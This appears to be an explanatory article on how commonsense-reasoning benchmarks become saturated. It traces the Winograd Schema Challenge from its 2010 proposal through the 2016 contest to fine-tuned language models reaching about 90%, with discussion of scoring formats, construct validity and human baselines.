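# Benchmark saturation in commonsense reasoning: how one dataset comes to dominate research and what happens when models pass it

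## Commonsense tests and the meaning of saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best AI systems score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them from one another. Most of the multiple-choice tests that researchers built to measure commonsense reasoning are saturated. Researchers at first expected each of the main tests to be difficult for machines, but systems passed most of them within a few years. Whether those systems showed common sense depends on what else could have produced their scores.

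Common sense in this field means something more basic than good judgement. In *Commonsense Reasoning*, Davis (2012) uses the term for both the knowledge of the world that every schoolchild has and the methods for drawing obvious inferences from it. Davis and Marcus give everyday examples in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*. If a six-foot person is holding a two-foot person and they are father and son, people know that the taller one is the father. If someone pulls a pin out of a carrot and reports that "it had a hole", the hole is in the carrot. A robot waiter that picks up a broken glass should not pour wine into it. Other inferences concern feelings or durations, such as that people tend to be happy when they receive gifts, or that cooking an egg takes less time than baking a cake.

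Most tests present such inferences as multiple-choice questions, mainly because these are easier to score reliably. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* that a computer can simply count correct choices, whereas automatic measures of free text agree only imperfectly with human judgement, and human judges are expensive and make mistakes. But the right answer is always among the options, so a system may find it without making the inference. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) adds that designers put many of these tests together ad hoc, with little apparent basis in a theory of what common sense consists of.

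A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The definition in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) also requires that a community of researchers adopt the dataset and its metric as a shared basis for comparison. The usual metric is accuracy, the percentage of items a system answers correctly.

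Accuracy is hard to interpret without two reference points. One is the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. A score of 75% is therefore more impressive on a four-option test. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a common correction that subtracts the chance level from the score and divides the result by the difference between a perfect score and chance. This puts chance at 0 and a perfect score at 1, so 75% becomes 0.50 on a two-option test and 0.67 on a four-option test.

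The other reference point is the human baseline, the score of a sample of people on the same items. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, response format and tools as the systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline.

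The systems tested today are mostly language models, programs that compute the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Developers first pretrain a model on large amounts of general text. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. For this they often use related data, which resemble the test items in form or content but do not include them. Researchers agree that contamination, where the training data include the test items themselves or close copies, is a fault.

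In a zero-shot test, the model has not been trained on the task, and the prompt, the text it receives as input, contains no worked examples. Hoffmann and colleagues tested without fine-tuning because fine-tuning makes it hard to tell how much of the model's knowledge came from pretraining and how much from the benchmark's own training examples.

### Two ways of answering a multiple-choice item

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two methods with an example in which a man puts bread in a toaster and pushes down the lever. The options for what he does moments later are taking out the toasted bread, watering the garden, starting to drive or opening a textbook.

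One method, called the cloze format, compares the probabilities of the options. The model receives the opening of the story without a list of the four possible endings, and the evaluator computes how probable each ending is as a continuation. The probability of an ending is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The most probable ending counts as the model's answer.

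In the other method, the prompt lists all four endings, labeled A to D, and the model picks a letter. The evaluator either takes the letter with the highest probability or lets the model write freely and finds the choice in its text.

Comparing probabilities introduces two biases. The first favours short options, because each additional token multiplies the total by a number below one. For example, an ending of three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a product of 0.125, while an ending of six tokens with a probability of 0.6 each has a product of about 0.047. The short ending scores higher even though its individual tokens are less probable. Evaluators therefore usually divide the logarithm of the product by the option's length in tokens, characters or bytes. The second bias is harder to remove. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points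 out that the method confuses the probability that an option is the answer with the probability that anyone would write those words. Dividing by the option's probability without the question partly corrects this, because the score then reflects how much the question raises that probability.

Generating a letter avoids both biases but requires the model to compare the listed options and match its choice to a symbol. The choice of format can change scores greatly. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models zero-shot in both formats. On HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the continuation of a short scene, the models averaged 70.8% by option probability and 34.4% by letter, not far above the chance level of 25%. But on CommonsenseQA, which asks direct questions about everyday things, they averaged 39.7% by option probability and 69.4% by letter. Lee and colleagues suggest that continuing a text is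 close to what models do in pretraining, while many direct questions make sense only with all the options in view. Adding up to ten worked examples to the prompt narrowed these gaps but often did not close them.

Evaluators tend to choose a scoring method that suits the model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark in more than a hundred languages, scores models that have only been pretrained by the probability they assign to each answer option, and instruction-tuned models by the answers they generate. The choice can also affect rankings. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian models under two defensible set-ups, which differed in answer format and several other settings, and one ranking was largely the reverse of the other.

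### Construct validity

A 36-point gap between two formats can hardly reflect a difference in knowledge about toasters. Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In the classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) write that the question arises whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality that has no agreed direct measure. Anxiety and common sense are both such qualities.

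Their plainest example is a test of mathematical competence. Suppose an observer watches students take it and finds that many of their errors come from misreading the questions. A low score no longer shows that a student is weak at mathematics, because poor reading would explain it equally well.

High scores likewise support a claim about an ability only to the extent that other explanations fail, and Cronbach and Meehl stress that negative results are important for ruling those explanations out. In another of their examples, a test correlates with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find almost no correlation between the test and social class, career aims or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation and strengthens the case for anxiety.

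A high score on a commonsense benchmark may reflect an artefact, an unintended regularity in the dataset that gives away the answer, rather than common sense. Hoffmann and colleagues checked for artefacts by hiding the question and having the model choose the most probable option. If the wording of the options contains no clues, the model should score near chance. On PIQA, a two-option test about physical tasks such as making a lantern, the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher scored 73.2% without the question and 80.5% with it, so most of its lead over chance required no reasoning about the task. On Social IQa, a three-option test about people's reactions and motives, Gopher scored 36.3% without the question, close to the chance level of 33%, and 50.2% with it, which makes its Social IQa score better evidence of common sense than its higher PIQA score.

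Practice is another rival explanation. Cronbach and Meehl borrow a distinction about coaching. A test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's intellectual work in school as well as the test score, but it has poor validity if coaching improves only test-taking. Fine-tuning a model on related data raises the same doubt, since it may improve the benchmark score without improving commonsense reasoning.

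Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied the effect of training on the test task in 56 models. With equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and the lead shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. On HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when scored by the probability they gave each option, but they had a large one once the researchers rewrote the items with lettered options. Practice with lettered questions is a better explanation for a lead that depends on the format than memorised test items are.

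Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score implies a conclusion only together with certain assumptions, and that broader conclusions need more assumptions. Researchers can infer that a model would do equally well on new items of the same kind if the test items are numerous, independent of the model and drawn at random from one source. To infer that the model has common sense, they also need reasons to think that the items represent common sense and that the model did not succeed by other means.

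Raji and colleagues doubt that anyone can supply such reasons for a general ability, because every dataset is specific and finite. Freiesleben and Zezulka are less pessimistic and advise narrowing the conclusion until the evidence supports it. In practice, only 53.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity.

### Human baseline, ceiling and the power to separate systems

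When people say AI has "beaten" or "solved" a benchmark, they can mean three different things. The best system may have reached the human baseline. It may have reached the ceiling, the highest score the test allows, which is below 100% when some items have wrong or ambiguous answer keys. Or the best systems may score so close together that the test no longer separates them.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) base their definition on the last two. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best systems and those systems are near its ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, they say it has stagnated. They leave out the human baseline, partly because good human figures are often missing and partly because systems that have all passed it may still differ measurably. They also derive a numerical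 index of saturation from the definition.

An invented test shows how the events can happen separately. It has 1,000 four-option questions, and the answer key is wrong for 40 of them, so a system that answers every question correctly scores 96%. By the usual statistical rule, if two systems score near 60%, luck in the choice of questions could plausibly explain a gap of less than about 4 points. Near 95%, it could plausibly explain a gap of less than about 2 points.

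| Human baseline | Three best systems | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91%, 87%, 83% | The leader has passed the human baseline, and nothing else has happened |
| 98% | 96%, 88%, 80% | The leader has reached the ceiling, and nothing else has happened |
| 90% | 61%, 60%, 59% | The test has stopped separating the systems (stagnation) |
| 90% | 95.6%, 95.2%, 94.9% | All three events have happened (saturation) |

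The human baseline of 98% is above the ceiling, which can happen if the people answered only 100 of the questions and none of those had a wrong key. An evaluator who overlooked this would keep waiting for systems to reach a human score that is not possible on the full test.

The boundaries are less clear with real benchmarks because nobody knows the exact ceiling and few evaluators estimate the noise in the scores. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Akhtar and colleagues concede that this often makes saturation and stagnation hard to tell apart. The difference still matters because a stagnated test, unlike one at its ceiling, may separate systems again when a new kind of model appears.

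A saturated benchmark is no longer useful for ranking systems, but if the test is valid, saturation is a good result because it shows that machines can do the task. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87%. Researchers regard it as essentially solved, and the scores support the modest claim that programs can read single handwritten digits of that kind. Akhtar and colleagues likewise count saturation as progress when a benchmark measures a clearly defined ability well. Systems can also reach near-perfect scores because of artefacts or practice with the format, and those scores don't show whether the systems have the ability.

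## The Winograd Schema Challenge before any program passed it

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of machine intelligence meant to replace the Turing test. Its questions ask which of two people or things a pronoun refers to. For most of the following decade, programs did little better than chance.

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that we should say a machine thinks if an interrogator cannot tell it from a person after a long typed conversation. Levesque agreed that machines should be judged by their behaviour, but objected to using conversation as the test. As Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern explain in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), a machine in Turing's test has to pretend to be a person, for example when someone asks how tall it is. It can also evade questions. In the Loebner competition, a restricted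 version of Turing's test, the winning programs filled most of their five minutes with small talk and stock jokes. Judges may also disagree about the same transcript. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced ten of thirty judges that it was human, which Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, attributed to its skill at shallow conversation.

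Multiple-choice questions avoid these problems because a program has to choose an answer instead of deflecting with a joke, and a computer can do the marking. The questions still have to require thought. Levesque and colleagues considered captchas, which ask a person to read a distorted number, but found them too narrow. They could imagine a program learning from an enormous database to read such numbers as well as people do, without thinking in any general sense. Pronouns seemed safer to them because interpreting one may require almost any kind of everyday knowledge.

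### The six conditions

The test takes its name from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" refers to the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it refers to the demonstrators. Readers make the switch because they know that a council has reason to refuse a permit if it fears violence or if the demonstrators advocate it.

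A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, called the special word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. The first sentence of Levesque's best-known schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", where "it" refers to the trophy. The second sentence replaces "big" with "small", so "it" refers to the suitcase.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a history that two of the test's founders helped to write, list six conditions on a schema:

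1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. The natural reading of the pronoun differs between the two sentences.
4. Simple facts about which words can describe which things do not settle the answer. Linguists call such facts selectional restrictions.
5. Counting which words often occur together in text does not settle the answer either.
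6. Both sentences sound natural and people understand them easily, ideally without noticing the ambiguity.

The fourth condition rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", where "carcinogenic" can replace "pregnant". Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. The fifth rules out "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", where "slow" can replace "fast". Either vehicle could be going fast, but "racecar" and "fast" tend to appear together in text. Levesque and colleagues repaired this schema by changing "racecar" to "delivery truck".

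They called a schema that met the fifth condition "Google-proof" and expected that access to a large body of English text would not help a program much. But the condition is hard to check. Kocijan and colleagues point out that nobody had specified which texts the counts should come from, and that Google's results change over time and from one user to another. The line between selectional restrictions and common sense is often just as unclear. Other researchers later found that word association alone could solve some of the published schemas.

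### Why the program sees one sentence of each pair

For the test, the organisers planned to keep a collection of schemas secret and pick one sentence at random from each pair. The program would read, for instance, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small," and choose whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase.

Always choosing the first noun phrase is a reasonable strategy in ordinary English, where a pronoun at the start of a clause refers more often to the subject of the previous clause than to its object. On the trophy schema, a program that does this is right if the word drawn is "big" and wrong if it is "small". Each word is drawn half the time, so the program has a 50% chance of being right.

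The same holds for any other cue that does not depend on the special word, such as the length of the noun phrases or the connecting word between the clauses. A program that relies on such a cue would give the same answer to both sentences of a pair, and that answer is correct for exactly one of them. The program is tested on one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so its expected score is 50%, however well the cue works in ordinary text.

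A program with an expected score of 70% must answer both sentences correctly in at least 40% of the schemas. Suppose it answers both correctly in a share *c* of the schemas and both wrongly in a share *w*, and gives the same answer twice in the rest, getting one of the two right. Its expected score is *c* + (1 − *c* − *w*)/2, which equals 1/2 + (*c* − *w*)/2. A score of 70% therefore requires *c* − *w* = 0.4, and since *w* cannot be negative, *c* must be at least 0.4.

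This argument does not cover cues that involve the special word. A program that links "fast" with racecars and "slow" with school buses gets both sentences of the rejected schema right. Only the fourth and fifth conditions exclude such cues, and they depend on the schema writer's judgement. The random draw guarantees that a program scoring well above 50% is responding to the special word. Whether it could do so without understanding the sentence depended on what statistics over text could achieve. In 2012, "The Winograd Schema Challenge" treated the answer as clear, calling a statistical solution to the councilmen example "wildly implausible".

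### Writing the schemas

Levesque's first paper contained eighteen schemas. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the others in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month and nearly always producing three schemas an hour. The published collection grew to 150 schemas. A stricter machine-readable version, WSC285, contains 285 individual sentences. Many researchers report scores on only the first 273, known as WSC273, to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

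Levesque and colleagues had expected schemas to be easier to write, estimating that a set of about 100 would take one or two weeks. They also hoped for separate libraries of schemas for different difficulty levels and subjects, such as time or physical objects, so that researchers could progress in stages.

Winograd schemas are hard to write. One near miss by Levesque and colleagues was "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", where the winner is obviously Bill. Changing "jealous" to "pleased" should make Frank the winner, but Frank might be pleased for Bill. They fixed the schema by making Bill a longtime rival and having Frank feel either "vindicated" or "crushed". Kocijan and colleagues describe a schema that could not be fixed, in which Tom's books are full of mistakes and some of "them" are either "foolish" or "worthless". Because "foolish mistake" is a much more common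 phrase than "foolish book", a program could find the answer from word frequency alone.

When a sponsor offered to fund a regular competition, the organisers needed new questions faster than anyone could write schemas. For the first round they therefore collected pronoun problems from books, which have no matching second sentence. In one, Mama sits down beside Sarah, strokes her hair and lets the child weep, and it is hard to find a small change that would make Sarah the one doing the comforting. In another, from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as if it were her own. "She" has to be Mrs. March, because the wording implies that the baby belongs to someone else. Morgenstern and colleagues also valued such problems because they are common in real text, whereas schemas are artificial, and because they may draw on knowledge that a few schema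 writers would not think of.

Without a second sentence in which the answer changes, drawing one of a pair at random no longer protected the test. A program that always picks the subject could beat chance simply because writers often use pronouns to refer to the subject.

### How well people do

Levesque and colleagues assumed that people would score close to 100%. In practice, most groups of adults scored between about 91% and 96%.

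| Questions | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 143 published schemas | 403 online workers | 92.1% |
| 89 unpublished schemas, in two half-sets | 9 adults for each half-set | 92% and 93% |
| 108 pronoun problems from books | 19 adults | 91% |
| 101 other pronoun problems from books | paid volunteers, all native speakers | 96% |
| A later test built from schemas (WNLI) | online workers | 96.1% |
| WSC273 | not described | 86.5% |
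| First 100 sentences of the collection | 126 pupils aged 11 to 15 | 60.8% |

The second and third rows come from *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016). They recruited 21 people, mostly computer science students, two thirds of whom were not native speakers of English. On three of the 178 schema sentences, fewer than half of the participants chose the intended answer, so some of the 7 or 8 points short of 100% reflect badly written questions rather than mistakes by readers. From these results, Davis and colleagues set the threshold for near-human performance at 90%, which they considered conservative.

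The human baseline of 86.5% is harder to explain. Kocijan and colleagues call it anomalously low and trace it to a paper on gender bias, where it appears in a footnote that gives no method. The figure also conflicts with the 92.1% that David Bender measured in 2015 on schemas from the same collection. The choice between the two figures determines whether a program that scored 90% would be above or below the human baseline.

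The pupils in the last row attended secondary school in Cyprus. *A Data-Driven Metric of Hardness for WSC Sentences* (Isaak and Michael, 2018) compares them with Bender's adults, who scored 91% on the same sentences. Most of the pupils spoke English as a second language, but the nine native speakers did slightly worse than the rest, at 54.8%. Isaak and Michael take this as a hint that age explains more of the gap than language does. Nine pupils are too few to settle the question, and low effort may also have reduced the scores, since the pupils took the test during a school break for a small chocolate bar. Still, the result fits poorly with the founders' belief that the trophy schema and others like it would suit anyone aged ten or over.

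### What so small a test can show

The founders wanted to tell guessing from human performance, and even 100 schemas were more than enough for that. A program with a true accuracy of 95%, about the human level, would average 95 correct answers out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A score of 50 is more than twenty standard deviations below that average, and Kocijan and colleagues put the odds of such a low score at around 1 in 10<sup>36</sup>. They contrast this with an election poll, where 100 voters would be too few because the pollster wants to tell 49% from 51%.

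Small improvements over guessing are hard to distinguish from luck. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *On the Evaluation of Common-Sense Reasoning in Natural Language Understanding*, asked how often guessing would produce a respectable-looking score on the 273 sentences. A guesser averages 136.5 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 8.3. Passing 55% requires at least 151 correct answers, which a guesser has a 4% to 5% chance of getting. If ten guessers take the test, the probability that all ten fall short is about 0.955 to the tenth power, or 0.63, so there is about a 37% chance that at least one passes 55%.

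Teams working on a public test can easily end up like those ten guessers. One team may try several versions of a program and publish the best, or several teams may try one version each and only the luckiest gets noticed. The collection had no separate questions for choosing between versions. When Trichelair and colleagues wrote, the best single programs scored around 55%, which was weak evidence that they had any common sense.

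Even a perfect score on 100 schemas would leave most everyday knowledge untested, a limit that neither calculation takes into account. Kocijan and colleagues note that the collection barely touches on crafts or farming, and that only one schema involves reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs.

### Programs that searched for the missing knowledge

Most early programs tried to carry out explicitly the reasoning that the challenge's founders believed people do silently. They extracted the key words and relations from the sentence, looked for relevant knowledge in a database or through a search engine, and passed both to a reasoning procedure that chose the pronoun's referent.

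Wikisense, an earlier program by Isaak and Michael, is a typical example. Given a sentence in which a cat catches a mouse because "it" was clever, the program searches Wikipedia for sentences containing combinations such as "cat" and "clever" or "mouse" and "clever". It parses what it finds, derives weighted rules, and answers if the rules favour one animal strongly enough. Otherwise it tries the next combination, and it may end up giving no answer. Isaak and Michael ran it on 100 sentences from the collection while varying the number of Wikipedia sentences it retrieved from 10 to 50,000. With more text, it gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. At best, the share of right answers was only 8 percentage points above the share of wrong ones.

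Some programs scored much higher on questions their developers had selected. Kocijan and colleagues cite a 2015 program by Arpit Sharma and colleagues that retrieved knowledge through Google and scored 69% on a chosen subset of WSC285. It scored at chance level when other researchers tested it on a different subset. Quan Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on pairs of causes and effects and reached 70% on a hand-picked subset, while a related system of theirs scored 52.8% on all 273 sentences, a result that could easily come from guessing. A developer who picks the questions can leave out types the program was never built to handle, so a score on a subset gives little evidence of how the program would do on the rest of the collection.

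Sharma's reasoning algorithm later solved 84.2% of WSC285 when a person prepared the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when an automatic parser processed the sentences. The algorithm's logic was mostly good enough when it had the right facts in the right form, but no program could reliably put them in that form. Kocijan and colleagues credit a rule-based program from 2018 with the first better-than-chance score on the whole of WSC273, 57.1%.

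### The 2016 contest

The challenge formally ran only once, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in New York in July 2016. Nuance Communications, a company that worked on conversational assistants, offered $25,000 for human-level performance. The first round had 60 pronoun problems from books. A program had to score 90% to reach the second round, which would have used 60 sentences from unpublished schemas. Commonsense Reasoning, the group promoting the contest, also announced smaller prizes for the top three programs that scored above 65%.

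Four teams entered six programs, and none won a prize. A program from the Open University of Cyprus and one of Quan Liu's three entries tied for the best score on the day, 29 out of 60 (48%), according to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*. Unexpected punctuation in the input file had caused trouble for Liu's programs. On a corrected file, two of them got 35 right, the 58% that most accounts give as the winning score. The lowest score was 32%.

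Guessing would have produced 44% instead of the usual 50% because some of the problems had more than two possible answers, as the organiser Charles Ortiz explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*. A guesser would get 35 or more right about 2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of six independent guessers would do so is roughly one in ten. The winning score is therefore only modest evidence of anything better than luck. Kocijan and colleagues add that most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and that this knowledge was of no use on new ones.

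Nobody qualified for the second round, so it never took place, and the contest did not test any program on a Winograd schema. The organisers offered another contest for 2018, but it did not go ahead, and Nuance withdrew its sponsorship.

Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum that a convincing win would have shown that the program had "a significant amount of commonsense knowledge" of the kind people use in daily life, but that other problems in AI would remain.

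### Early doubts, and why the founders went ahead

Others had doubted that conclusion from the beginning. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without addressing the problem of understanding. He admired Winograd's sentence but saw it as one type of example among thousands. He also feared that people who took up a narrow puzzle would be unlikely to go on to the deeper question of what understanding language involves.

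Two months later Ed Hovy, a researcher in language processing, told Leora Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. Vid Kocijan later built the first program to score far above chance while he was a graduate student. When Morgenstern presented the test at a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier said that challenges tend to get solved sooner or later, and asked whether passing this one would be enough to convince the founders that a program was intelligent. Dan Weld argued in 2015 that researchers would learn to game any narrow test without making real progress in the field.

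The knowledge behind the schemas was varied and often complex. One schema requires knowing that a sack underneath another cannot be moved first, and a second requires knowing that people ought to be grateful to a friend who has paid for their college education. Levesque and colleagues thought that a program able to use all this knowledge would know much more besides, and would have some way of learning the rest. They did not expect the success of statistical methods on limited tasks, such as summarising text, to extend to reasoning this deep. They thought programs with explicitly written knowledge were the most likely to succeed, although their rules allowed any method.

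They also provided no training examples, because they saw no point in teaching a program to solve Winograd schemas specifically. The test was for programs that claimed to handle pronouns in general. But the rules did not forbid collecting similar sentences and training on those, which is how programs later reached 90%.

These reasons rested on an inference from people to machines. Levesque and colleagues could explain how people answer such questions only by supposing that they draw on their knowledge. That may be true of people, but a program could reach the same answers in a different way. Hofstadter and Weld were in effect warning of this possibility, and the founders' argument did not rule it out. Kocijan and colleagues later called it a mistake to assume that commonsense knowledge was necessary for the task.

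In 2013, before he helped to organise the contest, Ortiz had proposed that a program should have to explain each choice, so that it could not pass on tricks alone. Other researchers made the same suggestion. The founders decided against it because they saw no clear way to grade the explanations, and automatic grading had been one of the main reasons for abandoning Turing's conversational test. Kocijan and colleagues suspect that this decision made the test easier to defeat, but they add that if the rules had required explanations, their paper would probably have been about how hard the explanations were to grade.

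## How fine-tuning on related data took Winograd scores from 57% to 90%

Between 2018 and November 2019, the best score on the 273 published Winograd sentences rose from 57.1% to 90.1%, close to what people score. The gains came from pretrained language models, and the best of these were first fine-tuned on thousands of similar pronoun problems. Researchers often changed the model and the fine-tuning data at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, but a few experiments come close to varying only one.

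*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) collects most of the scores in the table below. BERT (Google), RoBERTa (Facebook), and GPT-2 and GPT-3 (OpenAI) are pretrained language models.

| Date | System | Practice problems used for fine-tuning | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rule-based program with web search, by Ali Emami and colleagues | None | 57.1% |
| June 2018 | 14 small language models combined | None | 63.7% |
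| 2019 | GPT-2 | None | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | MaskedWiki and DPR | 72.5% |
| July 2019 | A hybrid system built on BERT | DPR | 75.1% (on 285 sentences) |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | None | 88.3% |

### Comparing two sentences

In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) used a language model in place of the search for explicit knowledge that earlier programs had relied on. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and had the model compute which of the two resulting sentences was more probable. For the trophy schema, the model compares "because the trophy is too big" with "because the suitcase is too big", each preceded by the rest of the sentence.

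As in the cloze format, the probability of each version is the product of its words' probabilities. The two versions are identical up to the substituted noun, so only the noun and the words after it can make a difference. Trinh and Le tried counting both, which they called full scoring, and counting only the words after the noun, which they called partial scoring. Some invented probabilities show why the choice matters:

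| | "the trophy" replaces "it" | "the suitcase" replaces "it" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the noun phrase | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Probability of "is too" after it | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "big" after that | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Partial score | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Full score | 0.0000006 | 0.000001 |

Partial scoring correctly picks the trophy. Full scoring picks the suitcase, only because "trophy" is a rarer word. If we replace "big" with "small", the probability of "small" might be 0.01 after "the trophy" and 0.02 after "the suitcase", so partial scoring would pick the suitcase. One of Trinh and Le's models scored 53.8% with full scoring and 56.4% with partial scoring.

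Trinh and Le reached 63.7% by combining 14 recurrent networks, an older type of model that processes text one word at a time. Ten of these were trained on general collections of news, web pages, encyclopedia passages and books, and together they scored 61.5%. For the other four, Trinh and Le built a corpus called STORIES. They ranked the documents in a large web crawl by how many word sequences each shared with the test questions, and kept the top 0.1%, nearly a million documents.

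The ranking did not use the answers, and even the best match scored only about 0.08 on a similarity scale where 1 is perfect. Still, a single model trained on STORIES scored 62.6%, more than an ensemble of the ten general models. Training on text that resembled the test therefore helped even before anyone fine-tuned a language model on Winograd-like problems.

Trinh and Le also looked for the words that decided the model's choice by comparing each word's probability after the correct noun with its probability after the wrong one. The special word followed the pronoun in 133 of the questions the model answered correctly, and in 97 of those it was one of the two most influential words. They saw this as evidence of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge", but a simple association between the special word and one of the nouns would produce the same pattern.

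In 2019, GPT-2 scored 70.7% with the same substitution method and no fine-tuning. GPT-2 was a transformer, a newer type of network that relates each word directly to the words before it.

### Practice on similar problems

Google had pretrained BERT partly by hiding words and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues applied the same method to pronoun problems in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019). They hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to the two candidates as replacements. If a candidate had several tokens, they put the same number of hidden tokens in the pronoun's place and averaged the log probabilities to correct for length.

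Without further training, BERT scored 61.9% this way. Kocijan and colleagues then fine-tuned it on pronoun problems with known answers. Fine-tuning adjusts a model so as to reduce a number called the loss, which they defined as

L = −log P(*c*₁) + α · max(0, log P(*c*₂) − log P(*c*₁) + β)

*c*₁ is the correct candidate, *c*₂ is the wrong one, and P is the probability of each given the rest of the sentence. The first term falls as the correct candidate becomes more probable. The second, the margin term, is zero if the log probability of the correct candidate exceeds that of the wrong one by at least β, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. After trying several values, the researchers chose α = 20 and β = 0.2, so the correct candidate must be at least about 1.22 times as probable as the wrong one to avoid the penalty.

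If the model gives the correct candidate a probability of 0.30 and the wrong one 0.40, the first term is 1.2 and the margin term is 9.8, for a loss of about 11. If the correct candidate has 0.33 and the wrong one 0.30, the order is right but the margin is too small, and the loss is about 3.2. If the correct candidate has 0.40 and the wrong one 0.30, the margin term is zero and the loss is 0.9. Training therefore mostly pushes the model to rank the two candidates correctly, which is all the test requires.

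The practice problems came from two sources. The Definite Pronoun Resolution (DPR) dataset contains 1,886 sentences that thirty undergraduates wrote in the style of Winograd schemas. Altaf Rahman and Vincent Ng published it in 2012 with looser rules than the challenge had, so word association can solve some of the items. In one pair, lions ate zebras because "they" are either "predators" or "meaty", and "predators" is associated with lions in almost any text. Kocijan and colleagues took DPR's training portion of 1,322 sentences, removed six that reappear almost unchanged among the 273 test sentences, and fine-tuned on the rest. They used DPR's other 564 sentences to choose settings.

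The researchers generated the other source, MaskedWiki, automatically. Their program searched Wikipedia for passages in which the same noun occurs twice, hid the second occurrence and used other nouns from the passage as wrong answers. This yielded about 130 million examples, from which they drew 2.4 million at random. They checked 200 by hand and judged 45% hard, 45.5% easy and 8.5% impossible to answer from the text. The remaining 1% were parsing errors. In one of the easy examples, the choice is whether a passage about singing refers to Gaga's voice or to syncopation's voice.

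Kocijan and colleagues tested the same BERT model with each combination of the two sources:

| Fine-tuning data | Score | Sentences correct out of 273 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 169 |
| MaskedWiki only | 61.9% | 169 |
| DPR only | 71.4% | 195 |
| MaskedWiki, then DPR | 72.5% | 198 |

Training on MaskedWiki alone added no correct answers, although it had more than a thousand times as many examples as DPR. Training on DPR alone added 26, and training on MaskedWiki first added only three more, which could easily be luck.

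One possible reason is that DPR's sentences come in pairs that differ in a special word, while MaskedWiki has no such pairs. To test this, Kocijan and colleagues fine-tuned the MaskedWiki-trained model on half of DPR, chosen in two ways. With one sentence from every pair, the model scored 66.3%, and with the same number of sentences in complete pairs, it scored 70.3%. The gap is only eleven test sentences, but it is in the expected direction, because a cue that doesn't depend on the special word can't give the right answer for both sentences of a pair.

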